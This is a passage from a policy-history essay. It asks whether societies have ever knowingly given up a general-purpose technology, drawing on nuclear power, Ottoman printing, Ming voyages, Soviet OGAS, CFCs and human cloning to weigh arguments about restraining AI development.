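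Poberejsky and Gex also find that patents for obtaining energy from radioactive sources fell from about 250 a year to around 30 in 1980. They take this as a sign that the accident stifled innovation, and estimate that reactors would otherwise be about three times as powerful. But patents on reactors themselves belong to a separate class, which they say fell less dramatically. The safest conclusion is that the accident led to the cancellation of many plants that were already in trouble and made new orders politically difficult for decades. If 40 per cent of the 124 cancellations came before the accident, it caused at most about 75, and probably fewer.

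Much of the trouble came from the industry itself and from its market. Pope describes how General Electric and Westinghouse sold early plants at fixed prices and at a loss, hoping to attract more orders. Utilities then ordered ever larger plants and often began building before the engineering was complete. They also expected electricity demand to keep growing by more than 7 per cent a year, but growth slowed to about 4 per cent in the 1970s. In the Pacific Northwest, a group of public utilities began five reactors and finished one, seven years late and at about eight times the original cost estimate. The group defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds in 1983.

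Cheaper fuels made matters worse. According to the industry's own account, the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*, no American reactor construction started between 1977 and 2013, largely because companies found gas more attractive and earlier projects had often run late.

Regulation is harder to separate from cost, because stricter rules raise costs. AI Impacts reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. It mainly blames safety rules, especially those that changed during construction, but could not tell whether activists had intended the delays and higher costs. Pope says that most studies found the regulatory costs largely justified by safety and security. If they are right, part of the price rise paid for protections that the early plants should have had.

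Comparing countries partly separates these causes. France's construction costs rose even though it had a single national utility, a standard design and protests that achieved little, which suggests that reactors can become more expensive without a successful opposition movement. South Korea started later and brought its costs down, which suggests that the rise was not inevitable. AI Impacts puts Korean construction costs at a quarter of American ones and uses this gap to estimate what better regulation could save. But the gap probably also reflects steady building of standard designs, which the World Nuclear Association credits with controlling costs in South Korea, China and Russia.

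Fear of nuclear weapons had a smaller effect on ordinary power stations. Brookings (2016) says that India's weapons programme, so soon after the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, strengthened the resolve of people who saw nuclear power and weapons as directly related. AI Impacts objects that this cannot explain why countries that could already build nuclear weapons turned against nuclear power.

Proliferation did matter for the plutonium economy that Seaborg had in mind. In 1977 President Carter halted plans for commercial reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, because plutonium can be used in bombs. In 1983 the Senate cut off funding for a breeder reactor, a type that makes more fuel than it uses. Liberal senators feared the spread of weapons, while conservatives thought the reactor would never be profitable. Later events supported the conservatives, because uranium turned out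 to be plentiful and France and other countries largely abandoned their breeders.

Opposition and cost also reinforced each other. Pope describes a spiral in which public opposition led to more regulation, which raised costs and delayed projects, which produced more opposition. Both contributed to the failure of New York's Shoreham plant. Lanouette's essay of the mid-1980s puts the plant's cost at $4.2 billion after 12 years of construction. It never entered commercial service, because the local government refused to take part in an evacuation plan and the owner agreed in 1989 to close it.

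For the United States as a whole, nuclear power was mainly a disappointment, though deliberate restraint also raised its cost and prolonged the halt in new plants. No study has convincingly measured how much of the outcome was due to restraint.

### Lang's estimate of the benefits forgone

Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, asks what the world lost when the expansion stalled. He uses the learning rate, the share by which the cost of building a technology falls each time its total installed capacity doubles. If cost changes with capacity X in proportion to X^b, the learning rate is:

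L = 1 − 2^b

For American reactors begun before the world's total reached 32 gigawatts, in the late 1960s, he finds that costs fell by 23 per cent with each doubling of capacity. After that, they rose by 94 per cent with each doubling. Similar reversals followed in Canada, France, Germany, Japan and India. In South Korea, which began building in 1972, costs fell by 33 per cent with each doubling.

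Lang then considers what would have happened if the early trends had continued. World capacity grew from 32 gigawatts to 497 gigawatts by 2015, about four doublings. If each doubling had cut American costs by 23 per cent, they would have fallen to a little over a third of their level at the turning point. Lang calculates a cost of $349 per kilowatt, compared with the actual $3,881.

He also makes two projections of how much more nuclear capacity the world would have built. In the lower one, countries keep adding 30 gigawatts a year from 1985, roughly the peak rate. In the higher one, construction continues to accelerate as it did from 1960 to 1976.

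| | Actual | Lower projection | Higher projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity in 2015 (gigawatts) | 383 | 1,096 | 2,366 |
| Deaths avoided | – | 4.2 million | 9.5 million |
| Carbon dioxide avoided (billion tonnes) | – | 69 | 174 |

The estimates assume that people would have used no more electricity than they did, and that each extra unit of nuclear power would have replaced coal power or, once there was none left to replace, gas. Lang calls the first assumption conservative because cheaper electricity would probably have increased demand and brought more people onto the grid.

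Other assumptions favour nuclear power. The early fall in costs came partly from small, simple plants and, if the data record what buyers paid, partly from manufacturers taking losses on fixed-price sales. The trend might therefore not have continued for 45 years. Lang replies that South Korea shows rapid learning is possible, but South Korea is only one country, and it benefited from others' experience. He also notes published criticisms of the cost data he relies on and a reply from the researchers who compiled the data.

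Lang supports his higher projection by noting that it agrees with forecasts from the 1970s, which put world nuclear capacity in 2000 at 913 to 1,722 gigawatts. But forecasters at the time badly overestimated the growth in electricity demand, so this agreement is weak support. The death toll also depends on the death rate assumed for coal, which is 60 per terawatt-hour for Lang and 25 for AI Impacts. Using 25 reduces the lower projection from 4.2 million deaths to about 1.7 million. Lang thinks his rate may be too low, because the coal plants that nuclear power would have replaced were old and dirty.

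Lang's estimate shows that the loss may have been very large, but "benefits forgone" in his title does not mean that anyone deliberately gave up benefits on this scale. He says he does not investigate the causes, although he suspects that growing public concern about safety was at the root of many of them. If physical difficulty or weak demand would have ended the early trend anyway, most of these benefits were never attainable. Showing how much of the loss people chose would take a separate study.

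### Is electricity the general-purpose technology?

A defender of the no-precedent claim can say that none of this matters, because electricity is the general-purpose technology and nuclear energy is only one way of making it. Electricity works the same in a factory whether it comes from uranium or coal. German industry went on using motors, lights and computers after Germany closed its reactors, so the country kept the general-purpose technology while changing the fuel it used to generate electricity.

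This objection is largely right about the reactors that countries closed. It also explains why closing them was possible, since other power stations could take over. A country that gave up electricity itself would lose far more.

But calling nuclear energy a mere source of electricity is partly hindsight. In 1955 an informed observer would have described it as a new source of heat, motion, explosive force and radiation, with electricity as one of several uses. The steam engine might look just as narrow if people had stopped developing it while it was still pumping water out of mines. Economists' longer lists of general-purpose technologies also count the railway separately from steam and the internet separately from the computer, so it would be inconsistent for those lists to exclude nuclear energy only because it is a source of electricity.

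The reply is weakened because people mostly didn't turn down the wider uses while they still looked promising. Nuclear aircraft were impractical, and nuclear cargo ships lost money. Some uses outside electricity survived where nuclear energy had a clear advantage, such as powering submarines and making radioactive materials for hospitals. Very cheap reactors might have opened up others, such as heat for factories or large-scale desalination, but this depends on Lang's cost projection. Nuclear energy therefore looks narrower in hindsight than it did in 1955, but the evidence since then suggests that it really did have fewer uses than people hoped.

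### The verdict

The answer depends on the definition, though less than it would for a technology that nobody had ever used.

| Definition | Does nuclear energy qualify? | Effect on the no-precedent claim |
|---|---|---|
| Many industries "are" using it | Only by way of electricity | None |
| Many industries "can" use it | Arguably, on the expectations of the 1950s and 1960s | Weakened by national refusals |
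| Protracted aggregate impact | Doubtful, at 9 per cent of the world's electricity | None |
| "Eventually" widely used | Not so far | None |
| Six characteristics | No, because coal and gas are close substitutes | None |
| Variety of uses, without the test of substitutes | Perhaps as a "failed" one | Slight, since cost explains much of the failure |
| Ruttan's list | Yes | Weakened by national refusals |
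| Candidate, judged by expectations at the time | Yes | Weakened by national refusals |

Individual countries have forgone nuclear power in all three ways. Denmark and Ireland prohibited it and never built a plant. Austria finished a reactor but never started it. Germany, Italy and Taiwan gave up nuclear power after years of use. The world as a whole has not forgone it in any of these ways. In mid-2026, 31 countries were operating reactors, and total output had just set a record.

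Germany is therefore a counterexample to the claim that no society has ever forgone a general-purpose technology only if one accepts Ruttan's classification and counts a single country as a society. The claim is more commonly read as being about the whole world, and on that reading nuclear energy shows only partial and local restraint. It still weakens the claim, because it shows that voters and governments can refuse a working technology that experts once expected to transform the economy, even at large cost.

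Nuclear energy is weaker evidence that such a refusal would last or spread. Italy went without reactors for 36 years, but then its lower house voted to prepare for their return. China kept building reactors while Germany closed its plants.

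## Using technologies that one region gave up and another kept

No country developed nuclear energy as fully as its early supporters hoped, so it is hard to say how much Germany gave up by closing its reactors. With older technologies, historians can sometimes tell what a society missed because another society developed the same technology fully.

Suppose only the United States had banned computers in 1950, while Britain had kept developing them. By 1990, British offices and hospitals would have shown what computers could do. Economists would have listed them as a general-purpose technology, even under a definition that requires wide use, and the Americans would clearly have forgone one. Comparing regions therefore avoids definitional exclusion. It also raises the recording probability, since people are more likely to notice that a country lacks a technology when its neighbours use it.

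Economists' longer lists of general-purpose technologies include the wheel, the printing press, the three-masted sailing ship and the internet. Each has a well-known story about a society that rejected it or something like it. All four stories contain some truth, but specialist historians have corrected each of them. In these stories, the Middle East abandoned the cart, the Ottoman sultans banned printing, Ming China gave up ocean voyages, and the Soviet Union cancelled its own internet.

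A weakness of this method is that a technology that transformed one place might have done little in another. Kathryn Schwartz, a historian of Ottoman printing, makes this objection in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023). She argues that scholars who keep asking why the Ottomans did not print are still assuming that print would revolutionise society. Success elsewhere shows what a technology can do, but historians also need evidence of what it would have been worth to the people who went without it.

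### Carts and camels

People probably first built wheeled vehicles in the Middle East, which was full of carts, wagons and chariots in ancient times. In the 1780s, however, the French traveller Volney wrote that he saw no carts or wagons anywhere in Syria. Bulliet (1973), in *Why They Lost The Wheel*, dates their disappearance to roughly the first five centuries AD. People gave up wheeled vehicles, but potters kept their wheels and farmers kept their waterwheels.

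People in the region gave up carts and wagons because pack camels were cheaper. In 301 the Roman emperor Diocletian issued an edict on prices, from which historians calculate that moving a load by ox-cart cost about 20 per cent more than by camel. Camels ate desert plants that no other animal wanted, and nomads bred them at no expense to farmers. A pack saddle also took far less wood than a wagon, in a region with few trees left. Nobody there had a harness that would let a camel pull a heavy wagon, so camels carried loads on their backs.

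Castro and Yazdani (2023) interview Bulliet in *Camel Caravans as a Mode of Production in Postclassical Afro-Eurasia* about how camels affected trade. He imagines a merchant in the year 900 who wants to send a ton of goods from Baghdad to Nishapur in Iran, a journey of about a thousand miles and 50 days. The merchant would need 33 porters, 16 donkeys with four drivers, or six camels with one man to lead them. Camels made it worthwhile to carry soap, paper and rice over distances that had previously made sense only for pearls and spices.

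Farmers and merchants stopped paying for wagons and rented camels from nearby nomads instead, until the wagon makers had no customers. No ruler ordered the change. *Land Transportation*, an encyclopedia article, adds that Arab camel breeders deliberately used their lower prices to drive carters out of business. This commercial strategy does not mean that society had decided against the cart.

Historians disagree about why carts disappeared when they did. People had already kept camels for thousands of years, and Bulliet (2012), in *Camels and Deserts*, recalls that his explanation by price did not account for the delay. He attributed the timing to a new camel saddle, which he thought had let nomads fight effectively from camelback, seize the caravan routes and bring their animals into farming districts. Macdonald, in *Was there a “Bedouinization of Arabia”?*, finds no basis for this, saying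 there is no evidence that Arabian nomads ever fought from camels if they could fight on foot or on horseback. If Macdonald is right, the timing needs another explanation, but the camel's price advantage does not depend on the saddle.

Carts survived where camels did poorly, such as in northern Turkey and on Iran's Caspian coast, so the popular idea that a whole civilisation forgot the wheel is misleading. Turkish migrants reintroduced a few wagons in the eleventh century, but camels remained cheaper. In a 1988 book quoted by No Tech Magazine, the historian George Basalla argues that pack animals had always carried a large share of the region's goods and that Western scholars overrate the wheel because their societies depend on it.

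Still, the region seems to have lost something in the long run. Bulliet points out that villagers without even a wheelbarrow could buy only what they could carry home, or load on a donkey if they had one. The region also missed the improvements in wheeled vehicles that began with European carriages in the sixteenth century and eventually led to railways and cars.

Dalgaard, Kaarsen and colleagues (2021), in *Roman Roads to Prosperity*, use the loss of the cart as a natural experiment. They divided the former Roman Empire into 693 areas and compared the density of Roman roads with present-day roads, population and night-time lighting. In Europe, areas with more Roman roads tend to have more modern roads and more economic activity. In the Middle East and North Africa they found no significant link, which they attribute to the roads falling into disrepair once caravans replaced carts. The study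 shows that abandoning the cart had lasting effects on where roads and wealth are found, but because it compares places within the same country, it does not show that the region as a whole became poorer.

Giving up the cart was an economic adaptation. The cart does not count as forgone, because something better for the purpose replaced it. People had used carts for some three thousand years and knew exactly what carts could do for them, but nobody in the year 400 could have known that carts would lead to railways.

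### Printing in Arabic script

The Ottoman Empire had printing presses more than two centuries before 1727, the date usually given for its first. In the usual story, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in the 1480s and Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. *The Müteferrika Press* (Sabev, 2025) describes the earlier presses. Jewish refugees from Spain and Portugal opened one in Istanbul in 1493, about half a century after Gutenberg began printing. Armenians followed in 1567 and Greeks in 1627, and from 1706 to 1711 Christians in Aleppo printed books in Arabic. But until the 1720s the empire had no press run by Muslims that printed in Ottoman Turkish, the language of government, which used the Arabic script.

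There is no good evidence for the bans either. Blair (2023), in her *contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz*, recounts that Schwartz searched for four decrees that scholars had mentioned and found that only two existed, neither of them a ban. The first, from 1588, allowed two Italian merchants to import books printed in Arabic, Ottoman and Persian. Leber (2025), in *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople*, notes that the decree also protected the merchants from interference by officials. The second, from 1727, authorised İbrahim Müteferrika, a Transylvanian convert to Islam, to print books in Istanbul. Schwartz traced the story of the ban to André Thevet, a French traveller who knew no Arabic and who asserted in 1584, without evidence, that the two sultans had forbidden printed books on pain of death.

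But printing did meet resistance. The sultan issued the 1588 decree because local Muslims had seized the merchants' books. A French naturalist who lived in Istanbul in the 1540s wrote that the authorities did not let Jewish printers use Arabic type. In 1634 a Jewish book collector who planned to print there said he would have to set his Arabic text in Hebrew letters, because "the Turks do not want it". No decree imposing this restriction has turned up, so it may have been informal. Müteferrika's permission excluded religious works, and the first officially approved Ottoman printing of the Qur'an appeared only in 1874.

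Many readers also seem to have preferred manuscripts. In the 1590s the Medici press in Rome printed three works in Arabic by Muslim scholars, including Avicenna's *Canon of Medicine*. In Istanbul in the early 1670s, the French scholar Antoine Galland saw a bookseller who could not sell a printed *Canon*, although he sold handwritten copies for far more. An eighteenth-century inventory found 3,906 copies of the three books still unsold in Florence. Poor distribution explains some of the weak sales, and European printers were notorious for errors in Arabic. Still, a businessman in Istanbul who heard about those sales would have had little reason to buy a press.

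Several European visitors blamed the scribes, who would have lost work, or the religious scholars who supported them. İstanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)* repeats a report that an attempt to start a press in the later seventeenth century failed after the scholars warned that scribes would suffer. It also repeats tales of officials throwing foreigners' printing equipment into the sea, but says nobody can verify them. In the 1720s, sixteen senior religious officials wrote in praise of Müteferrika's treatise recommending printing, so by then, at least, the religious establishment was not united against it.

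Educated Ottomans knew about printing long before they adopted it. The historian Peçevi, who died in 1650, described it as a strange but efficient art. The geographer Kātib Çelebi complained around the same time that without printing it was hard to illustrate even a single page with a map. Both saw practical advantages, but neither called for a press or predicted that printing would change science, religion and politics.

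When the government did set out the benefits of printing, in a decree of 1727, it permitted it. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, counts as many as ten benefits in the decree, which predicted that books would become numerous. But output stayed small for the rest of the century, and printing for Muslim readers became important only in the nineteenth. The slow start despite official approval suggests that weak demand had been a large part of the problem even before the decree.

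Ottoman printing is therefore a case of late adoption, caused partly by deliberate restrictions and partly by satisfaction with manuscripts. The delay lasted about 280 years for ordinary books in Turkish and longer for religious ones. The restrictions were real restraint, but they applied only to Arabic type and religious texts, and other communities in the empire were printing.

### The Ming voyages

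Between 1405 and 1433 the Ming court sent seven fleets to Southeast Asia and the Indian Ocean under the admiral Zheng He. Some carried more than 27,000 people, and the later ones reached Arabia and East Africa. In the popular account of what followed, China burned its ships, forbade its people to build new ones and left the oceans to Europe.

The court gave up a programme of state expeditions. A new emperor suspended it in 1424, his successor sent one last fleet in 1431, and later emperors sent none. The great ships decayed and nobody replaced them. An official is said to have hidden or burned Zheng He's records in the 1470s to prevent a revival, but historians doubt parts of the story. Chinese merchants kept sailing to Southeast Asia, many of them as smugglers. The dynasty had outlawed private overseas trade in 1371, long before Zheng He first set out, and it relaxed the ban in 1567.

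Historians give several reasons for the end of the voyages and disagree about how much each mattered. The fleets were very expensive, and the court was also paying for a new capital at Beijing and for wars against the Mongols, who captured an emperor in 1449. A restored canal carried grain to the north, so the government no longer needed a large fleet to move it by sea. Civil officials disliked how the voyages increased the influence of palace eunuchs such as Zheng He.

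The Chinese deliberately ended the voyages, but they did not give up the ocean-going ship. They had been building such ships with several masts for centuries. The expeditions mainly displayed the emperor's power and brought back envoys and tribute. They followed known routes to known ports, so nobody at court had reason to think that a few more would discover unknown continents. The officials who opposed the voyages thought they were a waste of money, so the voyages count as a disappointment rather than a forgone technology.

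The ban on private trade is better evidence of restraint. The Ming court knew overseas commerce was valuable, because earlier dynasties had collected large revenues from it, and gave up much of that income for almost two centuries to maintain security and control. But the ban restricted what people could do with ships, and smuggling was widespread.

### The Soviet computer network

In 1962 Viktor Glushkov, the head of a computing institute in Kyiv, proposed a network of computers to help run the Soviet economy. The project became known as OGAS, from the Russian for a national automated system. It would have used telephone lines to connect a centre in Moscow to as many as 200 regional centres and 20,000 local sites. On 1 October 1970 the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, declined to approve the full network.

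Maas, in Verfassungsblog, mentions briefly that a committee "pulled the plug". Benjamin Peters, whose *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016) is the main history of the project in English, describes a slower end. The government paid for separate computer systems in factories and ministries, many of which could not exchange data, and Glushkov kept campaigning for a national network until he died in 1982. Soviet computers did not join the international networks until 1990.

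Peters attributes the failure of the OGAS network more to rivalry within the government than to the party's fear of the free flow of information, which is a common explanation. The finance ministry and the central statistical office each resisted a system that the other might control, and managers were reluctant to let Moscow see their real figures. He contrasts this with the United States, where the state paid for the early network and researchers cooperated to build it. The failure of OGAS was thus mainly bureaucratic. People chose to block it to protect their own positions, not to protect society.

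It is also uncertain what the Soviet Union lost. The internet's success shows that computer networks can have very wide uses, but OGAS was a system for central planning. Its results would have depended on figures that managers had good reason to falsify. A working OGAS might have grown into something more general, as the American network did, or remained an expensive accounting system.

Glushkov came closer than anyone in the other three cases to seeing how general the technology was. He expected networks to bring electronic payments and paperless offices. Most of the officials who judged his plan saw a costly management tool. They were not unusually short-sighted, since the American network linked fewer than 20 sites in 1970 and its later spread surprised people in the West too.

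### What people knew when they turned away

| Case | What stopped or was delayed | Who decided | Kind of case | What people could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carts in the Middle East | Most wheeled transport, from about 500 until modern times | Farmers and merchants, one by one | Economic adaptation | The cart's existing uses, but not railways or cars |
| Ottoman printing | Printing in Turkish until 1727, religious works for longer | Officials in part, readers in part | Late adoption with some deliberate limits | Some uses, such as maps |
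| Ming voyages | State expeditions after 1433 | The imperial court | Deliberate choice, largely over cost | The value of trade, but not of unknown continents |
| OGAS | A national civilian network, proposed in 1962 | The Politburo and rival ministries | Bureaucratic failure | Wide uses for Glushkov, a planning tool for most officials |

No government in these cases recognised that a technology would transform most of the economy and then decided to do without it. The cases show that a society can miss out on a general-purpose technology without knowing it, because its existing methods work well enough or because the early version looks like a luxury. They are evidence against the idea that such technologies spread everywhere on their own, but poor evidence that a society would give up one it knew to be valuable. The Ottoman decree of 1727 points slightly the other way, since in it the government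 both set out the benefits of printing and approved it.

When people did knowingly hold back, they gave up only some uses of a technology. The Ming court restricted sea trade that it knew was profitable, but it kept ships. Similarly, many European states rejected genetically modified crops but kept other biotechnology.

Four famous cases can't establish a regional stopping rate, because they leave out all the places that adopted a technology without fuss. A full count of 24 technologies in ten regions would cover 240 decisions. Even if all four cases counted as forgone, they would make up less than 2 per cent of that total, and nobody has checked the rest.

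Even a complete regional count would not show how often the whole world forgoes a technology. When one region gave up a technology, rival states often continued with it. Europeans went on printing, the Portuguese reached India by sea in 1498, and the United States paid for its own computer network. The method needs one society to continue in order to show what the other gave up. If every region had abandoned a technology, no region's history would show what it could have become.

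## Separating the historical count from the economic incentives

A defender of the no-precedent argument can stop relying on the count of past cases and argue from incentives instead. A very useful technology earns profits for the companies that sell it, gives armed forces an advantage over their rivals, and creates groups of workers, customers and investors who would lose out if it disappeared. The more useful the technology, the stronger these incentives are, so societies mostly forgo technologies they can do without. If so, the number of stopped technologies missing from the economists' lists hardly matters, because most of them were of low value and are a poor guide to AI.

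The argument from economic incentives is better than the one from the historical count. But it relies on a historical claim, that forgone technologies were mostly of low value, and hindsight can distort that claim too.

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that efforts to prevent a technology's development will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", though governments may be able to delay or regulate it. Two years earlier, Erdil and Besiroglu had made the weaker claim that regulation was unlikely to block explosive growth from AI. All three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. (Matthew Barnett is not the Barnett who wrote about preventing extinction for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

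### How competition makes restraint hard

Allan Dafoe, who studied the history of technology before he joined Google DeepMind, explained the main mechanism in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Any group can ignore a new technology, but if another group uses it and becomes richer or better armed, the first group must eventually adopt it or lose resources to its rival.

Dafoe's main example is Japan. The Tokugawa government gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. About two centuries later, in 1853, Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to come back with more ships. After 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn all it could about Western industry. Dafoe overstates the case when he says Japan lost the technology of firearms, since farmers and local lords kept many old guns. But Perry's cannon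 clearly changed what Japan could choose, and that point doesn't depend on a list of general-purpose technologies.

The example also shows that competition can take a long time to force a society to adopt a technology. The sea protected Japan for two centuries, and Dafoe adds that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, although warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence governments. How long a society can hold back depends on how quickly its rivals gain from going ahead, and they could gain much faster from AI than they did from guns.

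Barnett and colleagues also argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas are substitutes at a similar price. They think nuclear weapons are a fairer test, since nothing else is nearly as powerful and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Yet states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they started or considered, according to Verfassungsblog. Some of these states could rely on an ally's weapons, so they had a substitute of a kind. Nuclear weapons therefore support the incentive argument for the world as a whole, which has never given them up, but support it much less for a single country.

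Barnett and colleagues' other examples are restrictions that failed. Catholic monarchs censored the printing press but could not stop Protestantism. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption by classing it as a munition, but gave up within five years as the software spread over the internet. These cases are good evidence that people get around controls on a technology they can easily copy. But they were chosen because the controls had failed, so they are poor evidence about forgoing a technology, as is England's old ban on exporting machinery, which Barnett and colleagues also cite.

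Workers, customers and investors press harder to keep a technology once it is in wide use, because millions of people would then miss it. At the laboratory stage, it has only a few hopeful investors. Restraint is therefore easiest early on, but that is also when it is hardest to know what a technology is worth.

### Judging the value of something nobody developed

Historians usually judge the value of a forgone technology years after people stopped it. By then, the decision to stop it has affected the value they are trying to measure.

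Suppose two equally promising new technologies each cost 100 to make at first and become 20 per cent cheaper every time total production doubles. People stop one after two doublings and let the other go through twelve. The stopped technology still costs 100 × 0.8², or 64, while the other costs 100 × 0.8¹², or about 7. The gap exists only because people stopped one of them, but an economist who later found the stopped technology about nine times as expensive might conclude that society had given up very little.

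A technology's low measured value may therefore be partly a result of stopping it. Stopping it may also have prevented the inventions that would have built on it and the industries that would have come to depend on it, as a ban on computers in 1950 would have done.

Hindsight can also make a stopped technology look too good, because nobody gets to discover its faults by building it. AI Impacts puts a very high value on geoengineering. If that estimate is right, geoengineering is a striking exception to the idea that people hold back only from low-value technologies. But the estimate is a forecast about something that nobody has done on a large scale.

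Valuations from the time of the decision avoid most of this problem. They include company budgets, the prices investors paid for shares or licences, and official estimates of costs and benefits. Estimates by people who stood to lose money if they were wrong are more reliable than those by enthusiasts. Valuations made before anyone proposed a ban are best, because investors pay less for a technology they expect governments to stop.

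Historians would also need the same kind of valuation for technologies that went ahead. Suppose they found 40 candidates, and informed people at the time had put a high value on 20 and a low value on the other 20. If people stopped eight of the low-value candidates and only one of the high-value ones, the incentive argument would have good support. If they stopped four of each, a high expected value would not have made a technology less likely to be stopped. Existing collections of abandoned technologies leave out the ones that went ahead, which this comparison requires.

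### CFCs: a known value and a replacement

The value of CFCs was already known by the 1980s, because companies had been selling them for about half a century to cool refrigerators, propel sprays, make foam and clean electronic circuits. Chemists warned in 1974 that the gases could destroy the ozone layer, 13 years before governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol.

In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the controls would cost the country tens of billions of dollars and bring benefits worth trillions, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It expected the United States to come out ahead even if it acted alone. Profits were therefore only part of the incentives, because a government that cared about its own citizens also had good reason to act.

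Some of the CFC substitutes that people usually cite to discount this case exist because of the regulations. Spray makers already had other propellants, but in the mid-1980s no company was making the main replacement for CFCs in car air conditioners and refrigerators on a commercial scale. Chemical companies had cut back their research on alternatives around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely, and returned to it when regulation seemed likely again. A historian who looks only at the outcome will overestimate how easy CFCs were to replace when governments decided to act.

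Drago makes a similar point about energy in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues. For a long time renewable power could not compete with fossil fuels. Governments and investors paid for it anyway, partly because of worries about the climate, and it became cheap. Whether a technology has a substitute can depend on whether people are willing to pay to develop one.

The phase-out of CFCs shows that governments can remove a profitable, widely used product from almost the whole world, but not that they could do so without a replacement, since people went on using refrigerators and air conditioners. The phase-out was also relatively easy because a few chemical companies made most of the gases, and some of them could expect to sell the replacements.

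### Human cloning: restricted before anyone knew its value

Governments acted first on human cloning. After Scottish researchers cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, President Clinton stopped federal funding for research on cloning people, and many other governments took similar steps.

Between 1997 and 2002, WIRED magazine regularly presented human cloning as inevitable, according to Karpf, who has been reading old issues for a book. The physicist Richard Seed, who said he would clone a person before Congress could forbid it, wrote in the magazine in 1998, "If I don't do it, someone else will." On its February 2001 cover, the magazine announced that someone would clone a human in the next 12 months. Michael Bishop, the president of the cloning company Infigen, told the magazine it had probably happened already because it was "too bloody easy". Infigen lost a patent dispute in 2003 and closed,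 and nobody has yet cloned a person.

Karpf thinks the predictions failed because the writers imagined a lone genius breaking the rules. Dolly took 277 attempts. A secret project to clone a human would have needed a whole team willing to deceive their university and risk their careers. Private investors seldom pay for basic research with such uncertain results, so the loss of public money mattered. If Karpf is right, the outcome was due partly to restraint and partly to technical difficulty. Scientists have since cloned monkeys, which suggests that the technical difficulty can be overcome.

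Barnett and colleagues admit that cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample". They discount it because cloning would take many decades to bring large competitive advantages, and only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. The point about delay is fair and does not rely on hindsight, because anyone in 1997 could see that a cloned child would need about twenty years to grow up. No one knows how large the advantages might eventually have been.

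Karpf himself relies on hindsight when he asks whether anyone today regrets the lack of clones. Few people do, but people who have never had a technology are poor judges of what they are missing. The old magazines are better evidence. Their writers had in mind customers such as grieving parents and rich egotists, so even the enthusiasts expected a narrow market.

For that reason, cloning does not contradict the no-precedent claim, though it does contradict a much broader 1998 statement by Andy Grove of the chip company Intel, quoted by Karpf, that "Whatever can be done, will be done." Karpf compares the cloning predictions with Sam Altman's suggestion that if OpenAI does not build artificial general intelligence, someone else will. The wording is similar, but private investors are funding AI, whereas they mostly stayed away from human cloning.

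### Repeated inventions and isolated societies

Barnett and colleagues claim more than the incentive argument requires. They say humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" no matter what people choose now. In their view, each invention becomes possible only after certain earlier ones, and somebody will make it soon after that.

The first kind of evidence Barnett and colleagues give is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process still used to make aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues also quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought that independent multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science and that single ones needed special explanation.

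They find a similar pattern in societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been developing separately for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigated farms, cities laid out in grids, money, tax officials and professional armies.

This evidence is also selected, because historians can count the inventors only of things that were invented. A small model with made-up numbers shows how much that could matter. Suppose every possible invention attracts three successful inventors on average, and the number varies by chance, following a Poisson distribution. Then 80 per cent of possible inventions have two or more inventors, 15 per cent have one, and 5 per cent have none. Suppose instead that half of all possible inventions are easy and attract four inventors on average, while the other half are hard and attract 0.1 on average.

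| | All equally easy | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| Known inventions with two or more inventors | 84% | 85% |
| Possible inventions that nobody makes | 5% | 46% |

A historian would see almost the same share of repeated inventions in both worlds, even though one is missing nearly half of the possible inventions. Barnett and colleagues could reply that very useful inventions attract many inventors, so the missing ones are mostly unimportant. That may be true, but to show it they would need to know the value of things that nobody invented.

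A more basic difficulty is that these examples provide hardly any evidence about an agreement that restrains everyone. Hall and Héroult both wanted to make cheap aluminium, and no government was trying to stop them. Their story is good evidence that the world would still have had cheap aluminium if one of them had given up. It is therefore also good evidence that one AI company would change little by pausing alone.

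The comparison of the Aztecs and the Spanish depends on which features and societies one picks. Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. The toys prove only that the Aztecs knew about wheels. Many historians think they had no wheeled transport because they lacked suitable draught animals, but Drago answers that people could have pushed carts.

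In *No True Scotland*, Maas explains how the choice of societies can decide the answer. If only societies with monuments, roads and an army count as civilisations, it is circular to say that all civilisations develop these things. Giving more weight to societies that competed successfully introduces survivorship bias. Maas also notes that much evidence has vanished, such as the enormous wooden towers that the Kushan rulers built near modern Peshawar in the second century, which burned down completely.

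Some inventions appeared long after the technologies they depend on. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* describes a database of more than 1,550 technologies and the links between them. Hourglasses need blown glass, which people were making about 2,000 years ago, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is a painting from 1338. The database includes only things that people invented, so it can show long delays but not technologies that were never developed.

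Drago mainly objects that nobody could ever prove Barnett and colleagues wrong. They first say that technologies appear almost spontaneously once possible, but later say only that people cannot stop those with large and immediate advantages. If someone names a technology that people did stop, Barnett and colleagues can answer that its advantages must have been too small. Drago is right that this is a danger, as it is with definitional exclusion. But Barnett and colleagues give an independent reason for discounting cloning, which is that its benefits would come slowly, so one could test their narrower claim by judging a technology's advantages before knowing whether people stopped it.

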